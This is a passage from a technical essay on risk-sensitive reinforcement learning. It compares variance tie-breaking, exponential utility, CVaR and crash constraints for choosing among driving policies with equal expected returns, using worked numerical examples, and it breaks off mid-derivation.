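The term with $V^*$ measures how much the outcome of the next step changes the expected total, and the other term is the average variance still to come. All the remaining policies have the same $V^*$, so the variance from the next step, which we call $c(s,a)$, depends only on the current state and action. We can calculate it for every remaining action before we know what the agent will do later.

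The lowest achievable variance therefore satisfies

$$\sigma_*^2(s) = \min_{a:\,Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s)} \Big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\sigma_*^2(s') \Big\}.$$

This is an ordinary Markov decision process with per-step cost $c(s,a)$ and discount factor $\gamma^2$, so any standard method will solve it. The agent gains nothing by choosing at random between tied actions, since the resulting variance is the average of the actions' variances.

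The recursion also gives the variance of any single policy, optimal or not, if we replace $V^*$ with that policy's own expected returns. In matrix form, it is Sobel's formula,

$$\sigma^2 = (I - \gamma^2 P)^{-1} c,$$

where $P$ contains the policy's transition probabilities and $c$ its one-step variances. So if the probabilities are known, we can find a policy's variance by solving one set of linear equations for the means and another for the variances, with no need for simulation. Sobel proves the formula by a longer route and credits Daniel Heyman with the observation that the law of total variance is enough.

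When $\gamma = 1$, the matrix $I - P$ is invertible only if every trip eventually ends and $P$ excludes the final state. Sladký derives the variance for processes that end in this way. *First Passage Optimality and Variance Minimisation of Markov Decision Processes* (Wu and Guo, 2015) extends variance minimisation among optimal policies to processes with unbounded rewards and varying discount factors.

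### A trip with two routes

Suppose a car can leave home by a side road or a motorway, and $\gamma = 1$. The side road gives a certain reward of 4, but the car then has to overtake a slow vehicle. Overtaking gives 6 with probability 99% and −94, for a crash, with probability 1%, so its mean reward is $5.94 - 0.94 = 5$. The motorway gives 5 with probability 90% and −5, for a jam, with probability 10%, so its mean reward is 4. The rest of the motorway trip then gives a certain reward of 5.

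Both routes have $Q^* = 4 + 5 = 9$, so neither is deleted. We then work backwards to find the remaining variance, which is $0.99 \times 0.01 \times 100^2 = 99$ after the side road, all from overtaking, and 0 after the motorway. The calculation at the start of the trip follows.

| Route | $Q^*$ | Variance from the first step | Variance still to come | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side road | 9 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
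| Motorway | 9 | $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10^2 = 9$ | 0 | 9 |

Under this rule the agent takes the motorway, even though the first reward there varies more than on the side road. If it compared only the variance of the next reward, it would take the side road and then have to overtake.

Every risk-averse designer would accept the motorway here, whether or not they measure risk by variance. The side road's total is 10 or −90, the same as the fast policy's, and the motorway's is 10 (90%) or 0 (10%). Replacing each motorway return of 0 with a gamble that gives 10 with probability 90% and −90 with probability 10% produces the side road's distribution. The gamble's mean is 0, so this is a mean-preserving spread. It adds $99 - 9 = 90$ to the variance. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, shows how to construct a sequence of such spreads whenever one simple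 lottery dominates another with the same mean.

Discounting can change which route the rule selects. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$ per time step and that the second part of either route comes 120 steps after the first. The two means remain equal, at about 5.5. But discounting reduces the variance from overtaking to 9% ($0.99^{240}$) of its full value, so the side road's total variance is about 8.9, while the motorway's is still 9. The rule now selects the side road, even though overtaking is as dangerous as before.

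Some researchers instead interpret the discount factor as the probability that the process continues for another step. The expected return is the same under both interpretations, but *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) proves that the variance is smaller when the discount factor is a weight on rewards. If the trip has a 1% chance of ending at each of the 120 steps, with no further reward, the variances are about 34.9 for the side road and 14.2 for the motorway, so a designer following the rule would again choose the motorway. A designer who breaks ties by variance therefore has to decide what the discount factor means. Setting $\gamma = 1$ avoids the problem for trips with a definite end.

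### Equal averages below the best

The algorithm works only for policies whose shared mean is the highest possible. Suppose a trip is equally likely to lead to junction A or junction B, and at either one the car can choose to earn 10 or 8 for certain. A policy that earns 10 at one junction and 8 at the other has a mean of 9. A policy that earns 8 at A therefore has a mean of 9 only if it earns 10 at B, so we can't delete actions one state at a time. We can when the target is 10, the highest possible mean, because earning 8 at either junction makes that mean impossible.

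The one-step variances are also no longer fixed, because they depend on the expected return from the next state. That expected return can now differ between policies even if they have the same mean return at the start of the trip.

Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gets round both difficulties by fixing the expected return from every state, and not only from the start. Let $\lambda(s)$ be the required expected return from state $s$. An action is allowed if

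$$E\big[r + \gamma\lambda(s') \mid s,a\big] = \lambda(s).$$

Xia proves that every combination of allowed actions gives a policy with the required returns, and that no other deterministic policy does. The rest of the algorithm works as before, with $\lambda$ in place of $V^*$. But this answers a narrower question, because the two policies in the junction example have different expected returns at each junction, so Xia's method never compares them.

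Xia tests the method on a problem with two states, a discount factor of 0.5 and 12 possible policies. Six of the policies have the same expected returns, 2.5 from one state and 4.5 from the other. The algorithm starts from one of these six, whose variances are 0.3222 and 0.2556, and reaches the one with the lowest variances, 0.2353 and 0.0588, in one improvement step.

But one of the other policies has higher expected returns, 2.64 and 4.57, and lower variances, 0.196 and 0.049. A designer who could choose any of the 12 would want that one. Minimising variance at a mean below the best is therefore of limited use unless something rules out the better policies. A designer choosing between only two trained policies doesn't need a search either, since she can apply Sobel's formula to each.

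### From variance to a little risk aversion

Two of the six policies in Xia's example have the same means and variances, so variance does not settle every tie. Jaquette's criterion, moment optimality, ranks policies by higher $E[G]$, then lower $E[G^2]$, then higher $E[G^3]$, then lower $E[G^4]$, and so on, using each moment only if all the earlier ones are equal. When the means are equal, comparing $E[G^2]$ is the same as comparing variances.

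The signs alternate because the criterion comes from an exponential utility function, $u(G) = -e^{-\beta G}$, in which a larger $\beta$ means stronger risk aversion. Its expected value is

$$-E\big[e^{-\beta G}\big] = -1 + \beta E[G] - \frac{\beta^2}{2}E[G^2] + \frac{\beta^3}{6}E[G^3] - \dots$$

If $\beta$ is small enough, the first term in which two policies differ outweighs all the later ones. Jaquette therefore describes moment optimality as equivalent to being "a little risk adverse", and shows that a stationary policy, which always follows the same rule in the same state, can achieve it. *Markov decision programming* covers a version for processes that end when they reach a particular state.

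This partly answers the objection that the tie-breaking rule violates continuity. With finitely many policies, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser with a small enough positive $\beta$ makes the same choice as the rule. The rule still violates continuity if the designer has to rank every possible gamble.

How small $\beta$ has to be depends on the policies. The fast policy has a variance of 99 and the erratic policy 99.0025, so the tie-breaking rule prefers the fast policy, despite its crashes, by a margin of 0.0025. An exponential utility gives the same ranking only if $\beta$ is below about 0.0000008, and few designers who call themselves risk-averse would choose a value that small. At any larger value, the possibility of a crash outweighs the difference in variance.

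In 1972, Howard and Matheson applied exponential utility with an ordinary, not vanishingly small, coefficient to Markov decision processes. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* maximises the certainty equivalent, the certain return with the same expected utility:

$$\mathrm{CE}_\beta(G) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\big[e^{-\beta G}\big] \approx E[G] - \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) \quad \text{for small } \beta.$$

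Because of this approximation, researchers often treat exponential utility as a more manageable form of the mean-variance objective. The approximation is exact if the return is normally distributed. Otherwise, it is accurate only if $\beta$ times the distance of a return from the mean is small. The fast policy's return, which is usually 10 and occasionally −90, is far from normal.

| $\beta$ | Mean minus $(\beta/2) \times 99$ | Exact value, fast policy | Exact value, erratic policy |
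|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.505 | 8.30 | 8.51 |
| 0.05 | 6.525 | −8.12 | 6.62 |
| 0.1 | 4.05 | −43.99 | 4.70 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the approximation implies that the designer would accept a guaranteed trip about 2.5 minutes longer than the steady policy's to avoid the fast policy. The exact calculation gives about 17 minutes. The approximation is close for the erratic policy, because that policy's returns are never more than 10 points from the mean. A designer who uses variance instead of exponential utility therefore gets nearly the right answer for delays but badly underestimates her aversion to a rare crash.

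Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, use the same expansion with the opposite sign for $\beta$, and also describe exponential utility in terms of robustness. In the risk-averse case, the certainty equivalent is the lowest value of the expected return plus a penalty that an imagined opponent can achieve by changing the probabilities of the outcomes. The penalty grows as the new probabilities move further from the original ones, and it is weaker when $\beta$ is larger. For the fast policy at $\beta = 0.05$, the opponent raises the probability of a crash from 1% to 60%.

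When $\beta$ is small, the opponent can make only slight changes, and the certainty equivalent falls below the mean in proportion to the variance. This gives even designers who don't mind spread a reason to break ties by variance. The tie depends on estimated probabilities, and a policy with higher variance is more sensitive to small errors in them. If the true crash rate is 2% rather than 1%, the fast policy's mean is 8, while the steady policy's is still 9. An error in the other direction would favour the fast policy, so the argument will mainly persuade designers who worry more about being too optimistic than too pessimistic.

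*A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* shows that the optimal policy under exponential utility need not be stationary when rewards are discounted. A return that starts $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so the agent treats it as if its risk aversion were only $\beta\gamma^t$. In a finite problem, this coefficient eventually becomes so small that even an agent with strong initial risk aversion follows Jaquette's criterion, maximising the mean and using variance only to break ties.

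Mihatsch and Neuneier avoid the difficulties of learning with exponential utility by transforming the temporal differences, the errors in the agent's prediction from one step to the next, instead of the return. Granados and Pacheco keep the exponential objective, but have the neural network represent the logarithm of the exponential value, and normalise and clip its updates. On CartPole, a standard test in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, their version learned an optimal policy at all four values of $\beta$ they tried, while a network that represented the exponential value directly did so at only one.

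### What travellers will pay for reliability

The arguments so far show that a variance tie-break is coherent and easy to compute, but not that passengers want it. Transport economists have studied whether they do, using time and money instead of reward points. *Value of travel time reliability* (Carrion and Levinson, 2012) reviews their estimates of how much travellers would pay for journeys whose duration varies less.

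Researchers often report the result as a reliability ratio, which is the value of taking one minute off the standard deviation of a journey time divided by the value of taking one minute off its mean. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 0.5. The erratic policy's journey time has a mean of 51 minutes and a standard deviation of 9.95 minutes, so a traveller would accept a journey of guaranteed length that took about 5 minutes longer than that mean. The steady policy provides the guarantee without the extra 5 minutes.

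Estimates of the ratio differ, and Carrion and Levinson carried out a meta-analysis, a statistical comparison of results from many studies, to find out why. *Willingness to pay for travel time reliability in passenger transport* adds estimates for Australian toll roads, based on surveys in which people choose between hypothetical trips. It finds that the way a survey presents variability has an important influence on how much people appear willing to pay, both in money and relative to the value of saving time.

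This disagreement is a serious problem for a designer who wants to trade average journey time against reliability, because she needs to know the ratio. It matters much less for breaking ties, because any positive ratio, whether 0.1 or 2, favours the steady policy over the erratic one.

Standard deviation may still be the wrong measure of what travellers dislike. Some research uses scheduling models, in which people mind arriving earlier or later than planned, so the harm from an unpredictable journey depends on the appointment they are travelling to. Someone with a flight to catch minds arriving ten minutes late far more than arriving ten minutes early, but variance counts both equally.

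The evidence is also about delays. It supports choosing the steady policy over the erratic one, where only journey time varies, but how much a traveller would pay for punctuality is little guide to how much she would pay to avoid the fast policy's crashes.

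## The view that the worst outcomes should decide

Variance counts a return 99 points above the mean as heavily as one 99 points below it. To see what this leads to, suppose a car for hire takes a 52-minute route past a taxi rank. On 99% of trips nobody is waiting and the return is 8. On the other 1% the car picks up a second fare worth 100 points, and the return is 108. This windfall policy has a mean of $7.92 + 1.08 = 9$ and a variance of

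$$0.99 \times (8-9)^2 + 0.01 \times (108-9)^2 = 0.99 + 98.01 = 99,$$

exactly the same as the fast policy, although its rare event is a bonus and the fast policy's is a crash. The erratic policy, which is only ever late, has almost the same variance too.

Jaquette's moment criterion would rank the windfall policy above the fast one, because it compares third moments when means and variances are equal. Third moments don't affect how the erratic policy ranks against the fast one, because the erratic policy's variance is very slightly higher.

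A designer who thinks the worst outcomes should decide the choice of policy looks at the low end of the return distribution instead of the variance. The usual reason, given by Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, is that mean-variance objectives underestimate the risk of rare but catastrophic events.

### Quantiles, value at risk and CVaR

The quantile at level $\alpha$ is, roughly, the return that a policy falls below on a fraction $\alpha$ of its trips. At 50% it is the median. At low levels, people in finance call it the value at risk (VaR). Conditional value at risk averages the value at risk over every level from 0 to $\alpha$, which Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write as

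$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_\beta(G)\, d\beta.$$

For the fast policy, the value at risk is −90 at levels below 1% and 10 at levels above it. The worst 5% of trips therefore consist of the 1% that crash and another 4% that return 10, and their average is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-90) + 0.04 \times 10}{0.05} = -10.$$

| Policy | Mean | Variance | VaR at 5% | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 1% |
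|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Windfall | 9 | 99 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Erratic | 9 | 99 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| Fast | 9 | 99 | 10 | −10 | −90 |

CVaR at 5% distinguishes the three policies, which variance could not do, and ranks the policy that crashes on 1% of trips as the worst. Value at risk at 5% ranks that same policy as the best, because the crashes lie beyond the 5% quantile and don't affect it.

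Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the $\alpha$-quantile. That is correct for continuous returns but not for these. The fast policy's 5% quantile is 10 and no trip returns more than 10, so the formula would average every trip and give 9. A definition that works in both cases is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_y \Big\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha} E\big[\max(y-G,0)\big] \Big\},$$

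where the best $y$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. With $y = 10$, the fast policy's average shortfall is 1, and $10 - 1/0.05 = -10$ as before.

A return that second-order stochastically dominates another has no larger average shortfall at any threshold, so its CVaR is at least as high at every $\alpha$. A designer who breaks ties by CVaR therefore never strictly prefers a dominated policy. She also avoids the mistake of ranking the wider erratic policy, which returns 20 or −2, below the fast policy because of its higher variance. The erratic policy's CVaR at 5% is −2, so she prefers it to the fast policy.

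Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, proposes a different criterion: the designer sets a threshold, and the agent maximises the probability that its return reaches it. The steady policy reaches a threshold of 9 on every trip but never reaches 10, while the fast policy reaches either threshold on 99% of trips. Farhi uses the method to choose the route most likely to arrive within a time budget, which suits a traveller with a fixed deadline. But the criterion treats all failures alike, so a crash counts the same as arriving one minute late.

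### Coherent risk measures

Supporters of CVaR often point out that it is a coherent risk measure, a term Artzner and colleagues (1999) introduced for measures that meet four conditions. Delage (2025) states these conditions for costs in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*. If we take the cost of a trip to be minus its return and the risk to be minus its CVaR, then CVaR meets all four conditions and variance meets none.

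| Condition | Requirement | How variance violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | A cost that is never lower than another has at least as much risk | A certain cost of 10 has variance 0, but a cost of 1 or 3 with equal chance has variance 1 |
| Translation invariance | Adding a certain cost of 5 adds 5 to the risk | Adding 5 leaves the variance unchanged |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling a cost doubles its risk | Doubling a cost multiplies its variance by 4 |
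| Subadditivity | Two costs together have at most the sum of their separate risks | Two identical costs together have 4 times the variance of one, and the separate variances sum to only twice as much |

Coherence gives a designer little reason to prefer CVaR over variance when policies have equal means. If one return is never lower than another and their means are the same, the two returns are equal with probability 1, so variance cannot violate monotonicity. Its other failures of coherence are easy to repair. Standard deviation ranks policies in the same order as variance, and the mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation meets every condition except monotonicity. A better reason to use CVaR is that it treats an unusually low return from a crash differently from an unusually high return from a bonus, while variance penalizes both.

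Coherence helps explain why researchers prefer CVaR to value at risk. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, note that value at risk is not subadditive. One fast trip has a 1% chance of a crash, so its value at risk at 1.5% is 10. Two independent trips have a 1.99% chance of at least one crash, so the value at risk of their total is −80, although the separate values sum to 20. An operator who used value at risk would see no danger in either trip alone but serious danger in the pair. The CVaR of the pair at 1.5% is about −81, while the separate CVaRs sum to about −113, so CVaR correctly accounts for how rarely both trips go wrong together.

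### An opponent who changes the probabilities

Like exponential utility, CVaR can be described in terms of an imagined opponent. For CVaR at level $\alpha$, the opponent can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. CVaR is the lowest mean return the opponent can produce. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the opponent can raise the fast policy's crash rate from 1% to 20%, which gives a mean of $0.2 \times (-90) + 0.8 \times 10 = -10$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, the opponent can make a crash certain. The steady policy has a mean return of 9 whatever the opponent does.

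Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend this to a whole episode. Their opponent multiplies the transition probabilities at each step, but the product of the multipliers along any path must not exceed $1/\alpha$. Suppose the fast policy crashes only when a van pulls out and the car fails to stop. A van pulls out on 10% of trips, and the car fails to stop in 10% of those cases. With a limit of 20, the opponent can use a factor of 10 to make the van certain to pull out, which leaves a factor of 2 for the failure to stop. The crash rate is again 20%. Chow and colleagues prove that the worst mean under this limit equals the CVaR of the whole return, so an agent that maximises CVaR also protects itself against a limited amount of modelling error.

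CVaR guards against wrong probabilities only for events that the model contains. The opponent multiplies the model's probabilities, so it cannot introduce a speeding driver into a simulator where speeding drivers have zero probability. A designer worried about events missing from the model needs another safeguard.

### Learning from the worst episodes

A designer who can list every policy's returns can calculate CVaR directly. Otherwise the agent has to learn, and one common method is a policy gradient. Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The algorithm of Tamar and colleagues repeats these steps:

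1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy and record their returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$.
2. Sort the returns and take the one in position $\alpha N$ from the bottom, rounded up, as an estimate $\hat q$ of the $\alpha$-quantile.
3. For each episode with a return of at most $\hat q$, calculate how small changes in $\theta$ would affect the log-probability of the actions the agent took.
4. Weight each result by $R_i - \hat q$, add them up, divide by $\alpha N$ and move $\theta$ a small step in the resulting direction.

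In symbols, with $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$ for the probability of the action at step $t$ of episode $i$, the direction is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}).$$

The weights are never positive, so each step makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, especially in episodes far below the quantile.

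In an ordinary policy gradient, subtracting any constant from the returns doesn't change the average result. Here the constant has to be the quantile, because a change in the policy also changes which episodes are among the worst. Tamar and colleagues show that without the subtraction, the error in the gradient can be arbitrarily large. The formula with the maximum over $y$ explains why the quantile appears. For fixed $y$, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation of the shortfall below $y$. The best $y$ is the quantile, and a small shift in $y$ from there has no first-order effect, so one can hold $y$ constant when taking the gradient.

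Suppose an agent chooses between the steady and fast policies with equal probability, and learns from batches of 100 trips with $\alpha = 5\%$. If a batch contains one crash, the five worst returns are −90 and (almost always) four 9s. The quantile estimate is 9, so the crash gets a weight of −99, the other four trips get 0, and the agent becomes less likely to drive fast. But the chance of a crash on any trip is 0.5%, so about 61% of batches contain none. In those batches the five worst returns are all 9, so every weight is 0 and the agent learns nothing.

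Tamar and colleagues assume continuous returns, which rules out such a flat tail. Even then, the quantile estimate has a bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, and a small $\alpha$ makes the gradient noisy because few episodes contribute to it. They reduce the noise by importance sampling, which draws bad episodes more often than they naturally occur and reweights them to correct for this.

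*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but replaces any return above a cap with the cap itself. If the cap is the $\alpha$-quantile of returns under the policy with the best CVaR, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. However, nobody knows this quantile in advance.

Luo and Delage's objective is a weighted sum of two expressions for CVaR, the usual one and an average of quantiles. Both have the same value, but the agent can improve the quantiles step by step from all its episodes. They compared methods with only 20 episodes per update, so at $\alpha = 10\%$ the ordinary CVaR gradient depends on about two episodes. In a maze where the shortest path crosses a square with a very noisy reward, training with the ordinary gradient failed to produce a reasonable policy. Return capping achieved high returns but did not always settle on the safe path, while Luo and Delage's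 method settled on it quickly.

Luo and Delage's lunar-lander test is close to an exact tie in expected return. Landing on the right half of the ground adds noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100, so the side makes no difference to the expected reward for landing. Of the methods they compared, only theirs came close to always landing on the left. This is good evidence that the method can find a low-risk policy even when lower risk doesn't raise the expected reward. However, the noise is symmetric, so minimising variance would also mean landing on the left, and the test cannot show whether CVaR is the better tie-breaker. They also leave open whether their quantile updates converge from any starting point.

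### Acting on a learned distribution

The other common approach is distributional reinforcement learning. For each state and action, a neural network estimates several quantiles of the future return. The training rule for the 5% quantile raises the estimate slightly when a sampled return is above it and lowers it 19 times as much when a sampled return is below it. The two adjustments balance when 5% of returns are below the estimate.

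Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to make such an agent sensitive to risk. In each state, the agent scores every action by

$$U(s,a) = w\,E[Z(s,a)] + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z(s,a)],$$

where $Z(s,a)$ is the learned distribution of the return after that action and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Apart from occasional random exploration, it takes the action with the highest score and stores the reward and the next state. It then draws stored experiences at random. For each, it builds a target distribution by adding the reward to the discounted distribution for the best-scoring action in the next state, and adjusts the network towards that target. Only the choice of action differs from an ordinary distributional algorithm.

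The number of quantiles can change which policy the agent prefers. With 100 evenly spaced levels, at 0.5%, 1.5% and so on, the lowest five quantiles of the fast policy are −90, 10, 10, 10 and 10. Their average is −10, the correct CVaR at 5%. With 20 levels, the lowest is at 2.5%, where the quantile is already 10. The estimated CVaR is therefore 10, and the agent prefers the fast policy to the steady one, even if its network has learned every quantile perfectly.

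### One judgement for the trip or a new one at each step

A larger problem is that the plan with the best CVaR at the start of an episode may no longer have the best CVaR partway through. Gagne and Dayan illustrate this with a two-stage choice and $\alpha = 10\%$. At the first stage, the agent can accept a certain loss of 4 or take a gamble that pays 2 with probability 90% and otherwise leads to a second stage. There it can take 0 for certain or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 90% and loses 2 with probability 10%.

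When the agent plans at the start, the worst 10% of episodes are those that reach the second stage. If it plans to take the certain 0 there, CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, CVaR is the gamble's mean, $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$, so gambling is the better plan. But if the agent applies CVaR at 10% again when it reaches the second stage, it compares the gamble's worst 10%, which is −2, with a certain 0 and abandons its plan to gamble.

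An agent can avoid this inconsistency in two ways. It can commit at the start to the CVaR of the whole return, which researchers call static CVaR. In the example, the agent then has to raise $\alpha$ from 10% to 100% at the second stage, because reaching that stage already puts it among the worst 10% of episodes. Alternatively, it can use nested CVaR, which works backwards from the end and takes the CVaR of the CVaRs at each step.

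Static CVaR can make a delayed car take a risk that it would refuse if it were on time. Suppose 5% of trips meet a jam, after which the car will return −1 if it drives on safely. Overtaking would add 2 points with probability 99%, but would cause a crash and subtract 98 with probability 1%. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the jammed trips are the worst ones, so the objective depends only on their average return. Overtaking raises that average from −1 to $0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-99) = 0$, so the agent overtakes. On an ordinary trip that would return 9, the agent refuses the same manoeuvre, because a crash would create a new worst outcome. This difference follows correctly from the objective, but few designers who choose CVaR for safety would expect it.

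Nested CVaR avoids this but can be far too cautious. In the van example, the CVaR at 5% once the van has pulled out is −90, since the car fails to stop in 10% of such cases. The van pulls out on 10% of trips, so nested CVaR at the start is also −90, as if every trip ended in a crash. The opponent's limit of 20 now applies afresh at each step. Gagne and Dayan extend their example so that a chain of unlikely events, with a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from the start, leads to a loss of 5. An agent using nested CVaR at 10% accepts the certain loss of 4 to avoid it.

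Delage describes static risk measures as easy to interpret but possibly inconsistent over time, and nested ones as consistent but hard to interpret. Static CVaR seems to fit the choice between the steady and fast policies better, because the designer is comparing the returns of whole trips.

The distributional agents described above use neither. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) writes their learning target, with no weight on the mean, as

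$$Z(s,a) = R + \gamma Z(s',a'), \quad a' = \arg\max_b \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(Z(s',b)\big),$$

and reports counterexamples by Lim and Malik (2022) in which this rule finds neither the best static policy nor the best nested one. The examples here suggest why. In Gagne and Dayan's two-stage choice, the rule takes the certain 0 at the second stage and gets a static CVaR of 0 instead of 0.7. In the example with the van, suppose the car could instead abandon the trip for a certain −50. Nested CVaR would choose that over −90, but the rule looks at the whole distribution, finds a CVaR of −10, and sets off.

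### Solving for the CVaR of the whole return

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott introduced an exact method for solving static CVaR. Like the method of Han and colleagues for variance, it adds a running total of rewards to the state and uses an outer search. For each threshold $y$, the agent minimises the average shortfall below $y$, and the search finds the best $y$. In their version, the agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, which makes learning slow.

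*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads this reward over the episode. Suppose the threshold allows a car 55 minutes, ignoring discounting and the award for arrival. Under the older method, a car that takes 60 minutes loses 5 points at the end. Under the new one, it loses nothing for the first 55 minutes, then 1 point as each further minute passes. A 100-point crash with 25 minutes of the allowance left brings an immediate penalty of 75 points. Both methods give the same total.

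Muni and colleagues prove that, with discounting, their method converges from any bounded starting estimate. A single run covers every threshold, and therefore every $\alpha$. They tested it on a small grid where the agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As they lowered $\alpha$, the agent chose longer routes and entered fewer craters. So far the method works only with tables of states, and it has to round the running total to a set of discrete values. The bound on the resulting error is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so with the same rounding it is five times as large at 1% as at 5%.

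Chow and colleagues also proposed a dynamic programming method that tracked a changing $\alpha$ instead of the running total. Muni and colleagues report that Hau and colleagues (2023) and Godbout and Durand (2025) later found that this method does not recover the best policy. The equivalence between CVaR and the limited opponent does not depend on the method.

The exact solution has to keep track of past rewards. The jammed car's choice, for example, depends on how late it already is. Most policy-gradient methods search only among policies that depend on the current state. These policies are simpler to learn, but the best of them can have a lower CVaR than a policy that also uses past rewards.

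### Objections to CVaR

The choice of $\alpha$ is arbitrary, and it can reverse the ranking. For any $\alpha$ of at least 1%, the fast policy's CVaR is $10 - 1/\alpha$, which is −10 at 5%, 0 at 10% and 5 at 20%. The erratic policy's CVaR is −0.95 at all of these levels. Above about 9.1%, a designer who uses CVaR prefers the fast policy, which can crash, to the erratic policy, which can be late. Luo and Delage used 10% and 20% in their experiments, and either value would favor the fast policy here.

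Studies of human choices offer little help in setting the level $\alpha$. Gagne and Dayan fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people playing a game with small stakes. The CVaR model described about 40% of them better than a model based on averages did, and many of those people behaved as if $\alpha$ were below 20%. Their choices in the game don't establish how they would weigh a crash.

As a supporter of CVaR can point out, the steady policy beats the fast one at every $\alpha$ below 100%. This holds only because a guaranteed return has a higher CVaR than any variable return with the same mean, and comparing variances also favors the steady policy. The choice of $\alpha$ matters in the same cases where CVaR was supposed to improve on variance.

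Another objection is that CVaR ignores every return above the cut-off. An agent that maximises only CVaR at 5% would prefer a guaranteed return of 9 to a policy that returns 8.9 on 5% of trips and 1,000 on the rest. This is a strong objection to using CVaR as the only objective, and it is why Théate and Ernst add the mean to their score. The objection is much weaker when the policies have equal means. The mean is the weighted average of the worst 5% of trips and the other 95%, so if two policies have the same mean and the same CVaR at 5%, their other trips also have the same average return.

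A bigger problem with using CVaR as a tie-breaker is that it ignores how returns are spread within the tail. Suppose a scrape policy returns 10 on 95% of trips and −10, for a scraped door, on 5%. Its mean is 9 and its CVaR at 5% is −10, the same as the fast policy's. CVaR at 5% therefore doesn't distinguish between a minor scrape on one trip in 20 and a crash on one trip in 100. Yet the fast policy's returns are a mean-preserving spread of the scrape policy's, so every strictly risk-averse maximiser of expected utility would choose the scrape policy. Variance ranks the two correctly, at 19 for the scrape policy and 99 for the fast one.

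When all the means are equal, variance satisfies the independence axiom, but the same pair shows that CVaR still violates it. If a fair coin decides between the steady policy and the scrape policy, CVaR at 5% is −0.5. If it decides between the steady policy and the fast policy, CVaR is −0.9. A designer who follows CVaR is therefore indifferent between the scrape and fast policies on their own, but prefers the scrape policy when each is mixed with the steady policy.

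Lowering $\alpha$ to 1% separates the two policies, giving a CVaR of −10 for the scrapes and −90 for the crashes, but it requires more data. Even at 5%, the estimated CVaR of the fast policy falls by 20 points for each extra percentage point of crashes in the sample, while the estimated mean falls by 1. For a standard error of 1 point, a designer needs about 99 trips for the mean and 39,600 for CVaR. Exploration adds to the data needed, because an agent has to try unfamiliar actions to learn how bad they can be. To encourage this, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, temporarily shift probability from the low end of each estimated return distribution to the high end, most strongly where data are scarce.

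If the spread comes from rare crashes, variance has no advantage over CVaR here, because estimating either one depends on having crashes in the sample. A sample of 100 fast trips has a 37% chance of containing no crash. In that case, the estimated mean and CVaR are both 10 and the estimated variance is 0, so the fast policy looks better than the steady one on mean and CVaR and equally good on variance.

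## The view that accidents should be a constraint

Expected utility, variance and CVaR are all calculated from a single return for each trip, which combines a large penalty for a crash with a reward for minutes saved. Some researchers leave crashes out of the return. They first limit the probability of a crash, or forbid the manoeuvres that lead to one, and then maximise expected return among the remaining policies. If one crash in a hundred trips is too many, the fast policy is excluded regardless of its mean return of 9.

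### Why a large enough penalty is hard to learn from

One argument for this view is more about learning than ethics. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes an agent learning to overtake. A trip without an accident returns between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre goes. An accident has probability $p$ and returns $-r$.

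If an accident has probability $p$ per trip and a penalty of $r$, accidents lower the expected return by $pr$. Suppose $p$ is one in a million and $r$ is 1,000, so that $pr$ is 0.001 points per trip. An agent gains the same amount by turning one failed manoeuvre in every 2,000 trips from −1 into 1, so it could raise its expected return by accepting the accidents in exchange for slightly more successes than that. To prevent this, $pr$ has to be large compared with the other rewards, so $r$ has to be much larger than $1/p$, which is a million in this example.

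Such a penalty has a drastic effect on the variance. If $R$ is the return of a trip, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \ge pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2,$$

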